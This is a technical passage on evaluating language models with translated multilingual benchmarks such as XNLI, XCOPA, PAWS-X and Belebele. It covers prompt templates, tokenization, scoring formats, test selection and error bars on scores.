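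Translating the English template by machine is cheaper. Lin and colleagues inserted each label word into the template before translating the three complete versions, which gave the translation system context for the word. According to their notes on XNLI, the harness developers translated their prompts word by word with Google Translate. Without context, a system may translate the wrong sense of a word such as "right", which can mean correct, the opposite of left or an entitlement.

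### Word order and grammar

English can put a cause after its result, as in "The shirt was clean because I bleached it". For Chinese XCOPA items that ask for a cause, Lin and colleagues' template puts the cause first:

因为 {option}, 所以 {premise}

In English this would read "because {option}, so {premise}". The model predicts the option before it processes the premise, so a program that scored only the option's tokens, as it would for an English prompt, would choose an answer without using the premise. The score must also include the premise's tokens.

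One could also score only the premise, given the option. Holtzman and colleagues show that this is equivalent to subtraction in theory, by a standard identity for conditional probabilities:

log *P*(*a* | *x*) − log *P*(*a*) = log *P*(*x* | *a*) − log *P*(*x*)

The last term is the same for every option, so both sides rank the options in the same order. Since the scored text is then identical for all options, length and wording no longer give any option an advantage. A real model's probabilities may not satisfy the identity exactly, so the two methods can disagree.

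Templates can also fail because words change form. *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a program for running tests in many languages, contains a Finnish prompt that asks for a translation from Vietnamese into Chinese. The template inserts both language names in their dictionary form, *Vietnamin kieli* and *Kiinan kieli*. Finnish shows "from" and "into" through noun endings, so the sentence is ungrammatical. The same can happen in any template that inserts a word or phrase into a sentence, so it is safer to insert complete sentences, as in XNLI.

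Punctuation causes smaller problems. A program has to remove the full stop from an XCOPA premise before adding "because", and Hindi and Chinese use different characters for a full stop. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, a report on choosing test tasks for nine languages, describes a template system that adapts the punctuation to each language.

### Uneven tokenization

Penedo and colleagues measured how finely tokenizers cut different languages, as the average number of tokens per word on Wikipedia text:

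| Tokenizer | English | Swahili | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.40 | 2.07 | 2.71 | 10.11 |
| Gemma | 1.31 | 1.84 | 2.22 | 3.51 |
| XGLM | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 2.24 |

Tokenization biases the choice between options when it differs within an item, as when one option contains a loan word or a foreign name that the tokenizer splits unusually finely or keeps whole. Unevenness between languages doesn't bias the choice directly. If every word in Telugu has ten tokens, both options of an item get longer by about the same factor, and their per-token averages keep their order.

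Splitting text into more tokens makes prompts longer, so fewer solved examples fit. XGLM accepts up to 2,048 tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that this leaves room for an average of 48 XNLI examples in English but 37 in Hindi. For PAWS-X, the averages are 34.5 in English and 23 in Japanese. The examples in each dataset are translations of one another. The difference matters little when a prompt includes four or five examples, but when a test calls for 32, a model may get fewer PAWS-X examples in Japanese than in English.

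Tokenization can also cause problems where the prompt meets the option. Programs often tokenize the two separately and join the results, but a tokenizer may split the joined text differently. In English, the problem is usually the space after "Answer:". Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends in a space produces a token sequence that was rare in training. The harness moves the space to the start of the option. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a template that adds one produces unnatural text. If the template omits the space, the tokens may still be unusual, because the tokenizer might have merged the last character of the prompt with the first character of the option had it processed them together.

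### The language of the instructions

The prompt template doesn't have to be in the same language as the item. An evaluator can put two Swahili sentences into the English XNLI template, giving a Swahili premise, then "right? Yes,", then a Swahili hypothesis. Few people write like this, but it avoids translating the template. Lin and colleagues also got better average zero-shot results from English templates than from translated ones.

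Luo and colleagues report that most evaluation programs use English prompts by default, whatever the language of the test. In GlotEval, the user can choose one prompt language for everything or a separate prompt for each language, with English used where no translation exists. GlotEval can also translate a prompt into more than 130 languages using Microsoft Translator.

Whether to write the instructions in English or in the language of the item depends on what the evaluator wants to know. With English, the instructions are the same for every language, so differences in score should come from the items. English instructions also suit models that learned to follow instructions mainly in English. But they can miss failures that someone who speaks only Swahili would run into, because that person would write the whole prompt in Swahili.

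The solved examples in a few-shot prompt can be in English, in the language of the test or in some other language, so a "four-shot XNLI score in Swahili" could refer to several different experiments.

### How the software puts this together

In the LM Evaluation Harness, a short text file defines each test. *Your First Task*, the harness's guide for new users, uses an English test of yes/no questions about a passage as its example. One line of the file gives the template, which is the passage, the question and the word "Answer:". Another gives the data field that holds the correct label, and a third lists the label words "no" and "yes". From this file, the program builds the prompts, gets the log-probabilities and computes the accuracy. A user can change "yes" to "true" by editing one word in the file.

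Biderman and colleagues switched ARC, an English science test, from cloze to letters by changing two lines. One change added the lettered options to the prompt, and the other made the program compare letters instead of option texts. Such changes are easy to make and hard to notice, so task files have version numbers that researchers can report with their scores. A task file can also define several formats. The LM Evaluation Harness's *Prompt Formats* shows one with a multiple-choice format and a free-generation format. The user can choose between them when starting the run, and otherwise the program uses the one listed first.

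LightEval, Hugging Face's evaluation program, treats the formats as separate tests. The catalogue published by OpenEvals lists each Belebele language it includes in cloze, multiple-choice and hybrid versions. Its 276 Belebele tests therefore cover 92 of the 122 language variants. The other 30 may be missing because the fixed words in the templates haven't been translated. Hugging Face reports that many languages still lack these translations, which leaves hundreds of tests unusable.

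The scoring rule can vary by language even within one project. Penedo and colleagues chose the rule for each test by how steadily the scores rose during training and how little they varied between training runs. For Belebele, they used the per-token rule in Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili and Thai, and the per-character rule in Arabic and Turkish. For XCOPA, they used the per-token rule in Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, and the per-character rule in Turkish. This suited their purpose of comparing models within a language. However, their Belebele scores would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model reads Turkish better than Thai, because the two scores come from different rules.

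## How well the converted tests work on autoregressive models

PAWS-X looked close to useless for testing the first multilingual generative models. Lin and colleagues ran all four sizes of XGLM, from 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters, on PAWS-X with up to 128 solved examples in the prompt, and accuracy stayed near 50% throughout.

*Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives scores by language for the version with 1.7 billion parameters. The evaluation used the same English template on 1,000 random pairs per language. For the second row of the table, the prompt included eight solved English examples.

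| | German | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 44.5% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 45.2% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 47.0% |
| Eight examples | 56.3% | 50.5% | 55.4% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 53.0% | 55.7% |

In 2019, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a far smaller encoder, on English pairs, and it averaged 78.6% on the six translated languages.

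XGLM may have been giving nearly the same answer to every pair. Blevins and colleagues took their items from development sets unless they stated otherwise, and 44.0% of the PAWS-X development pairs are paraphrases, so answering "yes" every time would score about 44% and answering "no" every time about 56%. The German score goes from almost exactly 44% to almost exactly 56%, and the French score does nearly the same. If XGLM was repeating one answer, the solved examples only changed which one. Checking this would require a count of its answers, because accuracy alone can't confirm it.

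Lin and colleagues suggest that the model struggled because PAWS-X pairs share most of their words by design. This overlap is hard for encoders too, since BERT did badly on English PAWS pairs until it was trained on similar pairs. The gap between 78.6% and XGLM's scores is therefore largely due to XGLM not having been trained on such pairs.

### The largest XGLM on XNLI and XCOPA

The 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM did better on the other two tests. On XNLI it averaged 46.3% without solved examples and 47.3% with four. On XCOPA it averaged 58.6% without solved examples, ranging from 47.4% in Quechua to 66.6% in Indonesian, and 62.0% with four.

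XNLI and XCOPA have different chance levels, so it helps to compare margins over chance. Without examples in the prompt, XGLM's margin was 28% of the fine-tuned XLM-R's on XNLI and 45% on XCOPA. This fits the expectation that generative models do better when the answer options can be scored as ordinary text. But XLM-R also had far less training data for XCOPA than for XNLI, which makes its XCOPA score easier to approach.

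XGLM scored 55.3% on XNLI in English, about nine points above its average across languages. XLM-R scores about 90% in English after fine-tuning, so most of XGLM's shortfall on XNLI is not caused by weaker performance in other languages.

Some of the score differences between languages are also hard to explain by how proficient the model is in each language. The table gives XNLI scores with the English template for XGLM and a GPT-3 model of similar size.

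| Model | Solved examples | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0 | 55.4% | 51.2% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4 | 53.0% | 48.3% | 46.4% | 48.5% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 0 | 55.3% | 50.8% | 42.3% | 39.1% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 4 | 52.6% | 49.4% | 45.6% | 45.8% |

Without examples, XGLM scored lower in Spanish than in Urdu (41.9%), although it was trained on far more Spanish text. One possible reason is the label words, which are "Yes", "Also" and "No". "No" is also a Spanish word, and "also" is a German word meaning "so" or "therefore", but none of the three is an ordinary French word. After a Spanish or German premise, the model may assign these words a high probability regardless of the hypothesis. Adding four examples raised the scores in Spanish and German but not in French, which is consistent with this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

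### Three causes of a low score

A model may get an item wrong because it doesn't understand the language. It may also understand the sentences but be unable to draw the inference or compare the meanings. Or it may have both the language and the ability but fail because the format is unfamiliar, so the template and scoring rule don't capture what it knows. These causes call for different remedies, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. An evaluator can try to separate them by changing one part of the test at a time.

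| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing language | Translate the items into English | The score rises |
| Unfamiliar format | Change the template, label words or scoring rule, or add solved examples | The score rises |
| Missing ability | Use English items and try several formats | The score stays low |

Lin and colleagues ran the first of these tests on their own copy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. When they machine-translated XNLI into English, the model scored 54.5% on items translated from Spanish and 48.7% on those from Urdu, against 54.6% on the English originals. Translation removed most of the difference between languages, but the model still got almost half the items wrong. These remaining errors come from the test format or from the model's lack of ability.

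Researchers can never fully separate a model's trouble with the test format from a lack of ability. Translating an item into English introduces errors, and it may also help with the format because the item then matches an English template. Researchers can infer missing ability only by ruling out other explanations, so a better prompt can always overturn that conclusion. Fine-tuning doesn't separate the two either, because thousands of labelled examples teach the format and the task at once.

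### The language of the template

The clearest evidence that the format is a cause comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who changed the template but kept the model and items the same. Native speakers wrote XNLI templates in four languages, and the researchers applied each template to items in all four. They tested XGLM 7.5B on the first 400 development items without giving it solved examples.

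| Template | English items | Chinese items | Spanish items | Hindi items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.8% | 48.5% | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 33.5% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 36.0% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 44.8% | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Hindi | 45.0% | 39.5% | 34.2% | 36.2% |

XGLM's accuracy on Chinese items was at chance with the Chinese template, but 48.5% with the English template and 44.8% with the Spanish one. A researcher who had used only the Chinese template would therefore have underestimated the model's ability in Chinese. The native template also gave a worse result in Hindi, but in Spanish it was better by almost nine points.

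Adding solved examples to the prompt fixed some of these failures. With four examples, accuracy on English items in the Spanish template rose from 39.2% to 49.9%, but accuracy on Chinese items in the Chinese template reached only 36.4%.

Small differences in wording also affect scores. XGLM scored 46.0% with a human translation of the English template into Spanish and 36.5% with a machine translation. For Hindi, it scored 3.5 points higher with the machine translation.

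On Chinese XCOPA items, the Chinese template scored 69.0% and the English one 63.0%. The comparison used 100 items, so the net difference is six answers and may be luck. Averaged over languages, English templates did best in most settings, and Lin and colleagues used them for their main results. They suggest that the best templates come from languages that have a lot of training text and whose words also appear in text in other languages. They also caution that the non-English items were translated from English, so they may suit English templates better than text originally written in those languages would.

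Changing the language of the solved examples had less predictable effects. Compared with a zero-shot prompt in a translated template, 32 English examples in an English template raised XNLI accuracy by 7.9 points in Thai and 7.4 in Urdu, but lowered it by 5.0 in Turkish and 4.6 in Bulgarian. Accuracy in Thai and Urdu had been near chance, so it had the most room to improve. Part of the gain also came from switching to an English template. When the zero-shot prompt used an English template too, the benefit of foreign-language examples mostly disappeared.

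### Belebele in 2023

Bandarkar and colleagues compared encoders and generative models on all 122 language variants. These are some of their results:

| Model | Procedure | Average | English | Variants at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | Five solved examples | 48.0% | 90.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | Instruction only | 41.5% | 78.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction only | 51.1% | 87.7% | 44.2% |
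| XLM-R Large | Fine-tuned | 54.0% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| InfoXLM Large | Fine-tuned | 56.2% | 79.3% | 67.2% |

InfoXLM, an encoder with 550 million parameters, had the best average of the five, but Llama 2 beat it by more than eleven points in English. GPT-3.5 led in roughly the 20 easiest languages but fell far behind the encoders after the first 40 to 50. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that much smaller encoders "still understand far more languages" than large English-centred models.

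The conclusion is plausible, because the encoders were trained on about a hundred languages in deliberately balanced amounts, while nearly 90% of Llama 2's training text was English. But the table can't establish it, because each group of models was tested differently. Before the test, the encoders were trained on English multiple-choice questions, while the base models were given only five solved examples. The chat models were given none, and they lost points for any reply that the evaluators' program couldn't match to an option.

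An encoder could score higher in Khmer because it handles Khmer better, because it had been trained on this kind of question or because it couldn't give an invalid answer. The two Llama 2 rows show how large such effects may be. The chat model is the base model with further training, yet it scored 12 points lower in English, a language both handle well. The chat training, the change of procedure or both must have caused the drop. It would be fairer to compare the encoders with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same training questions.

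Two further experiments kept the model fixed. In one, Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the instructions for Llama 2's chat model into the language of each test. The average fell from 44.9% to 38.7%, mostly because accuracy dropped below chance in languages where the model had already done badly. Translated instructions helped in its best languages, and the share of languages above 70% rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Instructions in a language the model handles poorly also make it harder for the model to answer in the required format. Bandarkar and colleagues reasonably conclude that English instructions aren't the main reason for low scores outside English.

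The other experiment, translate-test, put the passages, questions and options into English, which raised the chat model's average from 44.1% to 57.1% across 91 languages. The model scored above 50% in 71 of them, compared with 32 without translation, and only German and Italian scores were clearly better in the original language. The instructions were in English and the scoring was the same in both cases, so most of the 13-point gain must come from replacing text the model couldn't process. The remaining gap to its 78.8% in English includes any meaning lost or garbled in translation.

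Six of Belebele's languages appear both in their own script and in Latin letters. Bandarkar and colleagues expected the Latin versions to be easier for English-centred models, which have better tokens for those letters, but every model except Falcon did better in the native script. A low score in romanised Hindi may therefore mean that the model can't process that spelling of Hindi, a problem that would also affect people who type Hindi in Latin letters.

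Belebele scores also correlate strongly with XNLI scores when both come from fine-tuned encoders. Across three encoders and the 15 XNLI languages, the correlation is 0.85, though Belebele scores are about ten points lower. This suggests that both tests measure an encoder's ability in a language. Prompted scores on the two tests may not agree as closely.

### Which tests follow a model's progress

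A test that works on generative models should give higher scores as a model learns more of the language. Two linked projects checked tests for this. In 2024, Hugging Face collected 185 tests in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish, and kept 96 as a suite called FineTasks. For *FineWeb2* a year later, Penedo and colleagues repeated the selection with 197 candidates and kept 84. Each language version of a test counts separately, so Belebele could appear up to nine times.

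The researchers trained small models of about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 30 billion tokens of a single language. Models for the same language differed only in which web collection supplied the training text. Because each model learned only one language, its scores could not depend on knowledge transferred from English. The researchers ran the tests at regular intervals during training, without instructions or solved examples. The first round used 73,000 GPU hours.

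They looked for four properties and set thresholds for the first three:

1. Scores should rise during training. The rank correlation between training step and score, averaged over the models, had to be at least 0.5.
2. Noise should be low. Four extra models trained on unfiltered web text with different random seeds, and some with a different sample of the text. At each step, the researchers divided the mean score of the four, μ, by their standard deviation, σ. The average of μ/σ over training had to be at least 20.
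3. Scores should be above chance. With *b* for the chance level, (best final score − *b*) / σ had to be at least 3, with σ averaged over the last five steps.
4. The ranking of the models should be stable. For every two consecutive steps in the second half of training, they computed Kendall's τ = (*C* − *D*) / (number of pairs), where *C* is the number of pairs of models that kept their order and *D* the number that swapped.

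Penedo and colleagues found no reliable threshold for τ, so they reported τ but did not use it to reject tests. They relaxed the noise limit for tests in which the model writes its answer, because they wanted at least one such test per language. Some multilingual models do well on multiple choice but reply in the wrong language when they have to write an answer.

The noise criterion is weaker than it looks, because the mean score includes what a model would get by guessing. If all four models guess on a two-option test, their mean score is about 50%. If their scores have a standard deviation of one point, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 50, well above the minimum, so the test passes. The third criterion rules out such a test.

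These are the results for Belebele and XCOPA in the final selection:

| Test | Language | Length adjustment | Rise | Signal to noise | Above chance | Stable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Arabic | Character | 0.61 | 58 | 14.7 | 0.13 |
| Belebele | Chinese | Token | 0.51 | 74 | 15.4 | 0.70 |
| Belebele | French | Token | 0.85 | 34 | 5.7 | 0.39 |
| Belebele | Hindi | Token | 0.61 | 66 | 6.7 | 0.76 |
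| Belebele | Russian | Token | 0.81 | 62 | 19.3 | 0.71 |
| Belebele | Swahili | Token | 0.44 | 65 | 5.4 | – |
| Belebele | Thai | Token | 0.63 | 54 | 13.7 | 0.66 |
| Belebele | Turkish | Character | 0.50 | 48 | 5.9 | 0.09 |
| XCOPA | Chinese | Token | 0.80 | 77 | 15.1 | 0.69 |
| XCOPA | Swahili | Token | 0.82 | 75 | 4.7 | – |
| XCOPA | Telugu | Token | 0.77 | 69 | 6.0 | – |
| XCOPA | Turkish | Character | 0.61 | 81 | 11.4 | 0.66 |

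Belebele was selected for every language except Telugu, although in Swahili it misses the first threshold, which the paper says every selected test had to meet. Its rankings are unstable in some languages. In Turkish, its τ was 0.09, which means that almost as many pairs of models swapped places between one check and the next as kept their order. The Turkish τ for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was 0.90. Belebele can therefore show that a small Turkish model is improving, but it's a poor way to choose between two such models.

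Telugu was added to XCOPA after the original eleven languages. Thai, one of the eleven, is missing. Hugging Face had found all the Thai reasoning tests too noisy to use, and the Thai XCOPA items in particular may be faulty. When Lin and colleagues machine-translated XCOPA into English, their GPT-3 copy scored over 72% on the Turkish and Vietnamese items but 53.8% on the Thai ones. Its score on translated Thai XNLI items was normal.

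A test can pass these criteria even when scores are low. For XCOPA in Swahili, a ratio of 75 on scores a little above 50% implies noise of about 0.7 points. If noise at the end of training was typical, the best model scored above chance by about 4.7 times that amount, reaching roughly 53%. That is enough to detect learning, but it gives little indication of how much Swahili the model understood.

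XStoryCloze, which needs no label words or connecting words, did best of the translated tests. It passed in all six of the project's languages that it covers, including Swahili and Telugu.

XNLI has a more mixed record. In the 2024 round it met the criteria in six of seven languages and failed in Chinese. Hugging Face tried four implementations of the Chinese test before finding a reliable one, which was the only one created by native speakers rather than by machine translation. This description is puzzling because professional translators produced the original Chinese XNLI, but it suggests that the text or the template caused the failure. The six passes are good evidence that a label test can work on a generative model.

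By 2025, however, the selection no longer included XNLI in any of the nine languages, and it didn't include PAWS-X either. Penedo and colleagues list only the tests they kept, so it's unclear whether these two failed, were left out in favor of other tests or were never candidates.

Blevins and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt XNLI. They further trained eight copies of XGLM 1.7B, each specialising in two languages, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Average perplexity fell from 14.7 to 11.8, with improvements in all 16 languages, but the average XNLI score went from 44.9% to 44.2%. In Hindi, perplexity fell from 18.3 to 10.5 while the XNLI score dropped by more than two points. Some of the improvement in perplexity probably came from adapting to the style of the new training text, since perplexity was measured on text from the same collection.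 Even so, a sensitive test of Hindi should detect some of a change this large.

Models twice the size can still score too close to chance for the tests to be useful. In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) chose twelve benchmarks, including Belebele, XNLI and PAWS-X, because they expected small models to score clearly above chance on them. They trained models of three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With a standard tokenizer, the average score was less than two standard errors above chance in 16 of 22 languages. In Tamil it was 31.3%, the same as guessing would give. They used the tests to check that a new tokenizer did no harm and found no evidence that it did, but with scores this low, some harm could have gone unnoticed.

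### Why lettered options fail early in training

Both selection projects compared the probabilities of the option texts and left out the letters. In this cloze formulation, the model only has to assign a high probability to the text of the correct option as a continuation, a skill its training develops from the start. With letters, it has to compare the options, keep track of which letter labels the best one and predict that letter. Most web text, unlike quizzes and exam papers, doesn't require this.

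A model that hasn't learned the convention may favour whichever letter is most common in general, so its score ends up near chance even if it could have picked the right text. This may also partly explain why, with five solved examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 scored 37.3% on the English Belebele, while the 30-billion version scored 73.1%. It's hard to believe the smaller model understood so little of a simple English passage.

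Hugging Face switched to lettered options and five solved examples to test 35 large models, assuming they had trained long enough for this format. Some apparently hadn't. Sarvam-2B, which specialises in Indian languages, did very well in Telugu when it had to write answers, as did the Thai model Typhoon 8B in Thai. But such specialised models often scored close to chance on lettered tests of knowledge and reasoning. Hugging Face suggests that they may not have learned the lettered format, or may lack knowledge that other models pick up from English text. Since Sarvam-2B can write good answers in Telugu, a lettered test alone would have been misleading about its command of the language.

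### Encoders and generative models without task training

Most comparisons between the two kinds of model give the encoder thousands of labelled examples and the generative model a handful or none. Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*. They turned nine kinds of language task into true-or-false statements. For example, one template produces the statement that a word has the same meaning in two contexts. They then trained encoders to judge whether such statements are true, using at most 1,500 examples per task in each of 11 languages.

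To answer a new kind of item, the encoder scores one statement for each possible answer and chooses the one it rates most likely to be true. XNLI, XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XWinograd were not among the training tasks. The generative models were trained further on the same data, rewritten as instructions, and then tested with the prompts in the LM Evaluation Harness. The table gives selected results, averaged over languages.

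| Model | Parameters | XNLI | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | XWinograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (encoder) | 276 million | 47.8% | 65.5% | 73.5% | 54.8% |
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | 560 million | 45.8% | 64.4% | 78.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 34.1% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 44.4% | 60.3% | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 45.4% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 85.3% |
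| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 41.7% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 42.1% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

Elshabrawy and colleagues emphasise that small encoders can match models over a hundred times larger, but their XNLI results are more useful for judging the test itself. XLM-R scored 45.8% without training on XNLI, against 79.2% after training on its English examples. That 33-point difference is as large as the gap between the fine-tuned XLM-R and the prompted XGLM, so an encoder that hasn't been trained on the task does about as badly as a generative model that hasn't. The gap between XLM-R and XGLM therefore came mainly from training on the task, and it is poor evidence that autoregressive models are worse at inference.

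Larger models also don't reliably score higher on XNLI. Llama 3.1 did worse with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and the largest Qwen2 model scored below XGLM, which is a tenth of its size and three years older. If prompted XNLI mainly measured understanding, the large models should have been well ahead, as they are on XWinograd. The format is probably the greater obstacle, because the answer ("Yes", "Also" or "No") goes in the middle of a sentence, which has little in common with the instructions these models had just been trained to follow.

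The result reverses on XWinograd, where the generative models did better and the encoders scored little better than chance. Elshabrawy and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' training tasks, few of which involved working out what a pronoun refers to. The form of the test also helps the generative models, because they only have to compare the probabilities of two complete sentences.

The differences at the top of the XNLI column are too small to matter. Three training runs of mDeBERTa had a standard deviation of 1.65 points, more than its lead over the best generative model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that scored 46.5%. XLM-R has a real lead on XStoryCloze, but it is 9.0 points rather than the 10.5 the paper reports, because the paper compares it with Llama 3.1 70B when Gemma 2 27B scored higher. The study also tested the released instruction-tuned versions and reached largely the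 same conclusions. The generative models tested are all open models from 2024, so the scores are better evidence about the test procedure than about what the best generative models of 2026 can do.

Instruction tuning has helped much more on tests with answer options than on tests with labels. In Rajaee and colleagues' study, the instruction-tuned model Aya averaged 82.8% on XCOPA's low-resource languages without solved examples. XGLM, also tested without them, had scored below 62% in each of the languages its developers class as low-resource. On XNLI, Rajaee and colleagues had to merge two labels because Aya failed to predict "neutral". A model that can follow everyday causes and results in these languages probably understands the shorter XNLI pairs too, so Aya's trouble with "neutral" looks like a problem of format.

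Encoders had the advantage of being fine-tuned on labelled examples, and generative models can be fine-tuned the same way. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on English inference data, it came within about two points of XLM-R. An autoregressive model can therefore learn to use the three inference labels and apply them in other languages, which prompting alone had rarely shown.

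## How much a difference in score can mean

Two models that score 80% and 83% on XCOPA are only 15 items apart, and another 500 items of the same kind might have put them in the opposite order. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample of all the questions its developers could have written, and the score as an estimate of the model's accuracy on that larger set. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items, the standard error of the estimate is

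SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on XCOPA, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The table gives the figures for all four tests at 80% accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the margin for the difference between two models, assuming their results are independent.

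| Benchmark | Test items | Standard error | 95% interval | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | ±5.0 |
| Belebele | 900 | 1.3 | ±2.6 | ±3.7 |
| PAWS-X | about 2,000 | 0.9 | ±1.8 | ±2.5 |
| XNLI | 5,010 | 0.6 | ±1.1 | ±1.6 |

Halving a confidence interval takes four times as many items. The intervals are wider near 50%, where weak models tend to score. XCOPA's interval there is ±4.4 percentage points.

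These figures assume that every item is a separate draw. In Belebele, 412 passages have two questions each, and a model that misreads a passage may miss both. XNLI has three hypotheses for each premise, so its 5,010 test items use only about 1,670 premises. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. The sum is positive if the model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong. In the worst case, where the model gets either every item in a group right or every item wrong, Belebele's interval would grow from ±2.6 to ±3.6 and XNLI's from ±1.1 to ±1.9. The real effect is probably smaller. On RACE-H, an English reading test with more than three questions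 per passage, Miller found that the correction added only 10%.

If a model samples its written answers, the randomness adds more noise to its score. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, and further answers can cut it by at most two-thirds in total.

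Few published scores come with any of these figures. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for computing them, notes that researchers have mostly reported scores without error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation programs are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing models item by item

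Two models usually find many of the same items hard. If both answer the same items, part of the luck in the choice of items affects them equally and cancels out of the difference. With *r* for the correlation between their item scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

If the models are about equally accurate and *r* is 0.5, the standard error of the difference equals that of a single score. The margin for a difference on XCOPA then falls from ±5.0 to ±3.5 points.

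Only the items on which the models disagree affect the comparison. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 XCOPA items right and model B gets 415. If they disagree on 45 items, with B right on 30 and A on 15, the difference is 3.0 points with a margin of ±2.6, so B is probably better. If they disagree on 85 items, with B right on 50 and A on 35, the same difference has a margin of ±3.6, and the order could be due to luck. The average scores are identical in both cases. Readers can therefore judge a small gap only if researchers also publish each model's answers to individual items, or at least the correlation between the models' item-level results.

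The same calculation applies to one model's scores in two languages. Because the items are parallel, the estimate of a gap between French and Swahili is more precise than the two separate intervals suggest, although a bad translation can still cause the gap.

### Why translations add little precision

XCOPA has 5,500 test items across its eleven languages, and Belebele has 109,800 across its 122 variants. Using these totals for *n* would make the standard errors too small, because an item that is hard in Italian is often hard in Turkish too.

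On PAWS-X, errors in different languages tend to fall on the same items. The best system from Yang and colleagues got 61.7% of the items right in all seven languages and 32 items wrong in all seven. With the same accuracy in each language but independent errors, it would have got about 41% right in all seven and almost certainly none wrong in all seven.

Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and the clustered one was 1.62, or 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 versions were therefore worth about 700 independent problems. For *n* items in *L* languages, with an average correlation *ρ* between versions of the same item, the equivalent number of independent items is roughly

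*nL* / (1 + (*L* − 1)*ρ*)

Miller's result implies a *ρ* of about 0.28. If Belebele had the same correlation, its 109,800 items would give only as much precision as about 3,100 independent items, and the interval for an average of 80% would be ±1.4 points instead of ±0.2. Adding languages could never raise the equivalent number of independent items above *n*/*ρ*, which is about 3,200 for Belebele and 1,800 for XCOPA. The correlation will differ between tests and models, and it should be lower when a model can read only some of the languages. But an average over 122 variants clearly doesn't justify reporting differences of a few tenths of a point.

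### How high a score can go

Adding test items reduces sampling error but not labeling error. If some labels are wrong or disputable, even a perfect reader will score below 100%.

Conneau and colleagues recruited bilingual annotators, who chose XNLI's official label for 85% of English items and 83% of French ones. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±7 points because the annotators labelled only 100 items per language. These results suggest that a careful person without training would score around 85%.

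Scores above 85% are possible, since fine-tuned XLM-R reaches about 90% in English. A model with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples can learn which label crowd workers tend to choose in doubtful cases, and so agree with the majority more often than one person does. Human accuracy on the English data has also been estimated at 92.8%. On the 7% of items without a majority label, even a perfect reader could only guess the official answer. The upper limit in English is therefore probably in the low to mid nineties, but 85% is a fairer target for a model given only a prompt. Both figures must be lower in languages with more translation errors, such as Urdu.

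On XCOPA, 2.4% of the translators' votes differed from the majority, so a typical careful reader would score about 97.6%. The labels look reliable, because the translators' majority matched the original English label on all 100 validation items. That figure of 97.6% is also the ceiling in the other languages only if the translations preserved the answers.

Yang and colleagues' system got 32 PAWS-X items wrong in every language, and most of them are hard or ambiguous. One pair is labelled "paraphrase" although one sentence says that Sarah married "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" and the other says that Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea. Anyone reading the names literally would disagree with that label. If no good reader could match the label on any of the 32, the highest score such a reader could get would be 98.4%. The true maximum may be lower, since a model trained on similar data may have reproduced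 some of the other wrong labels and been marked correct.

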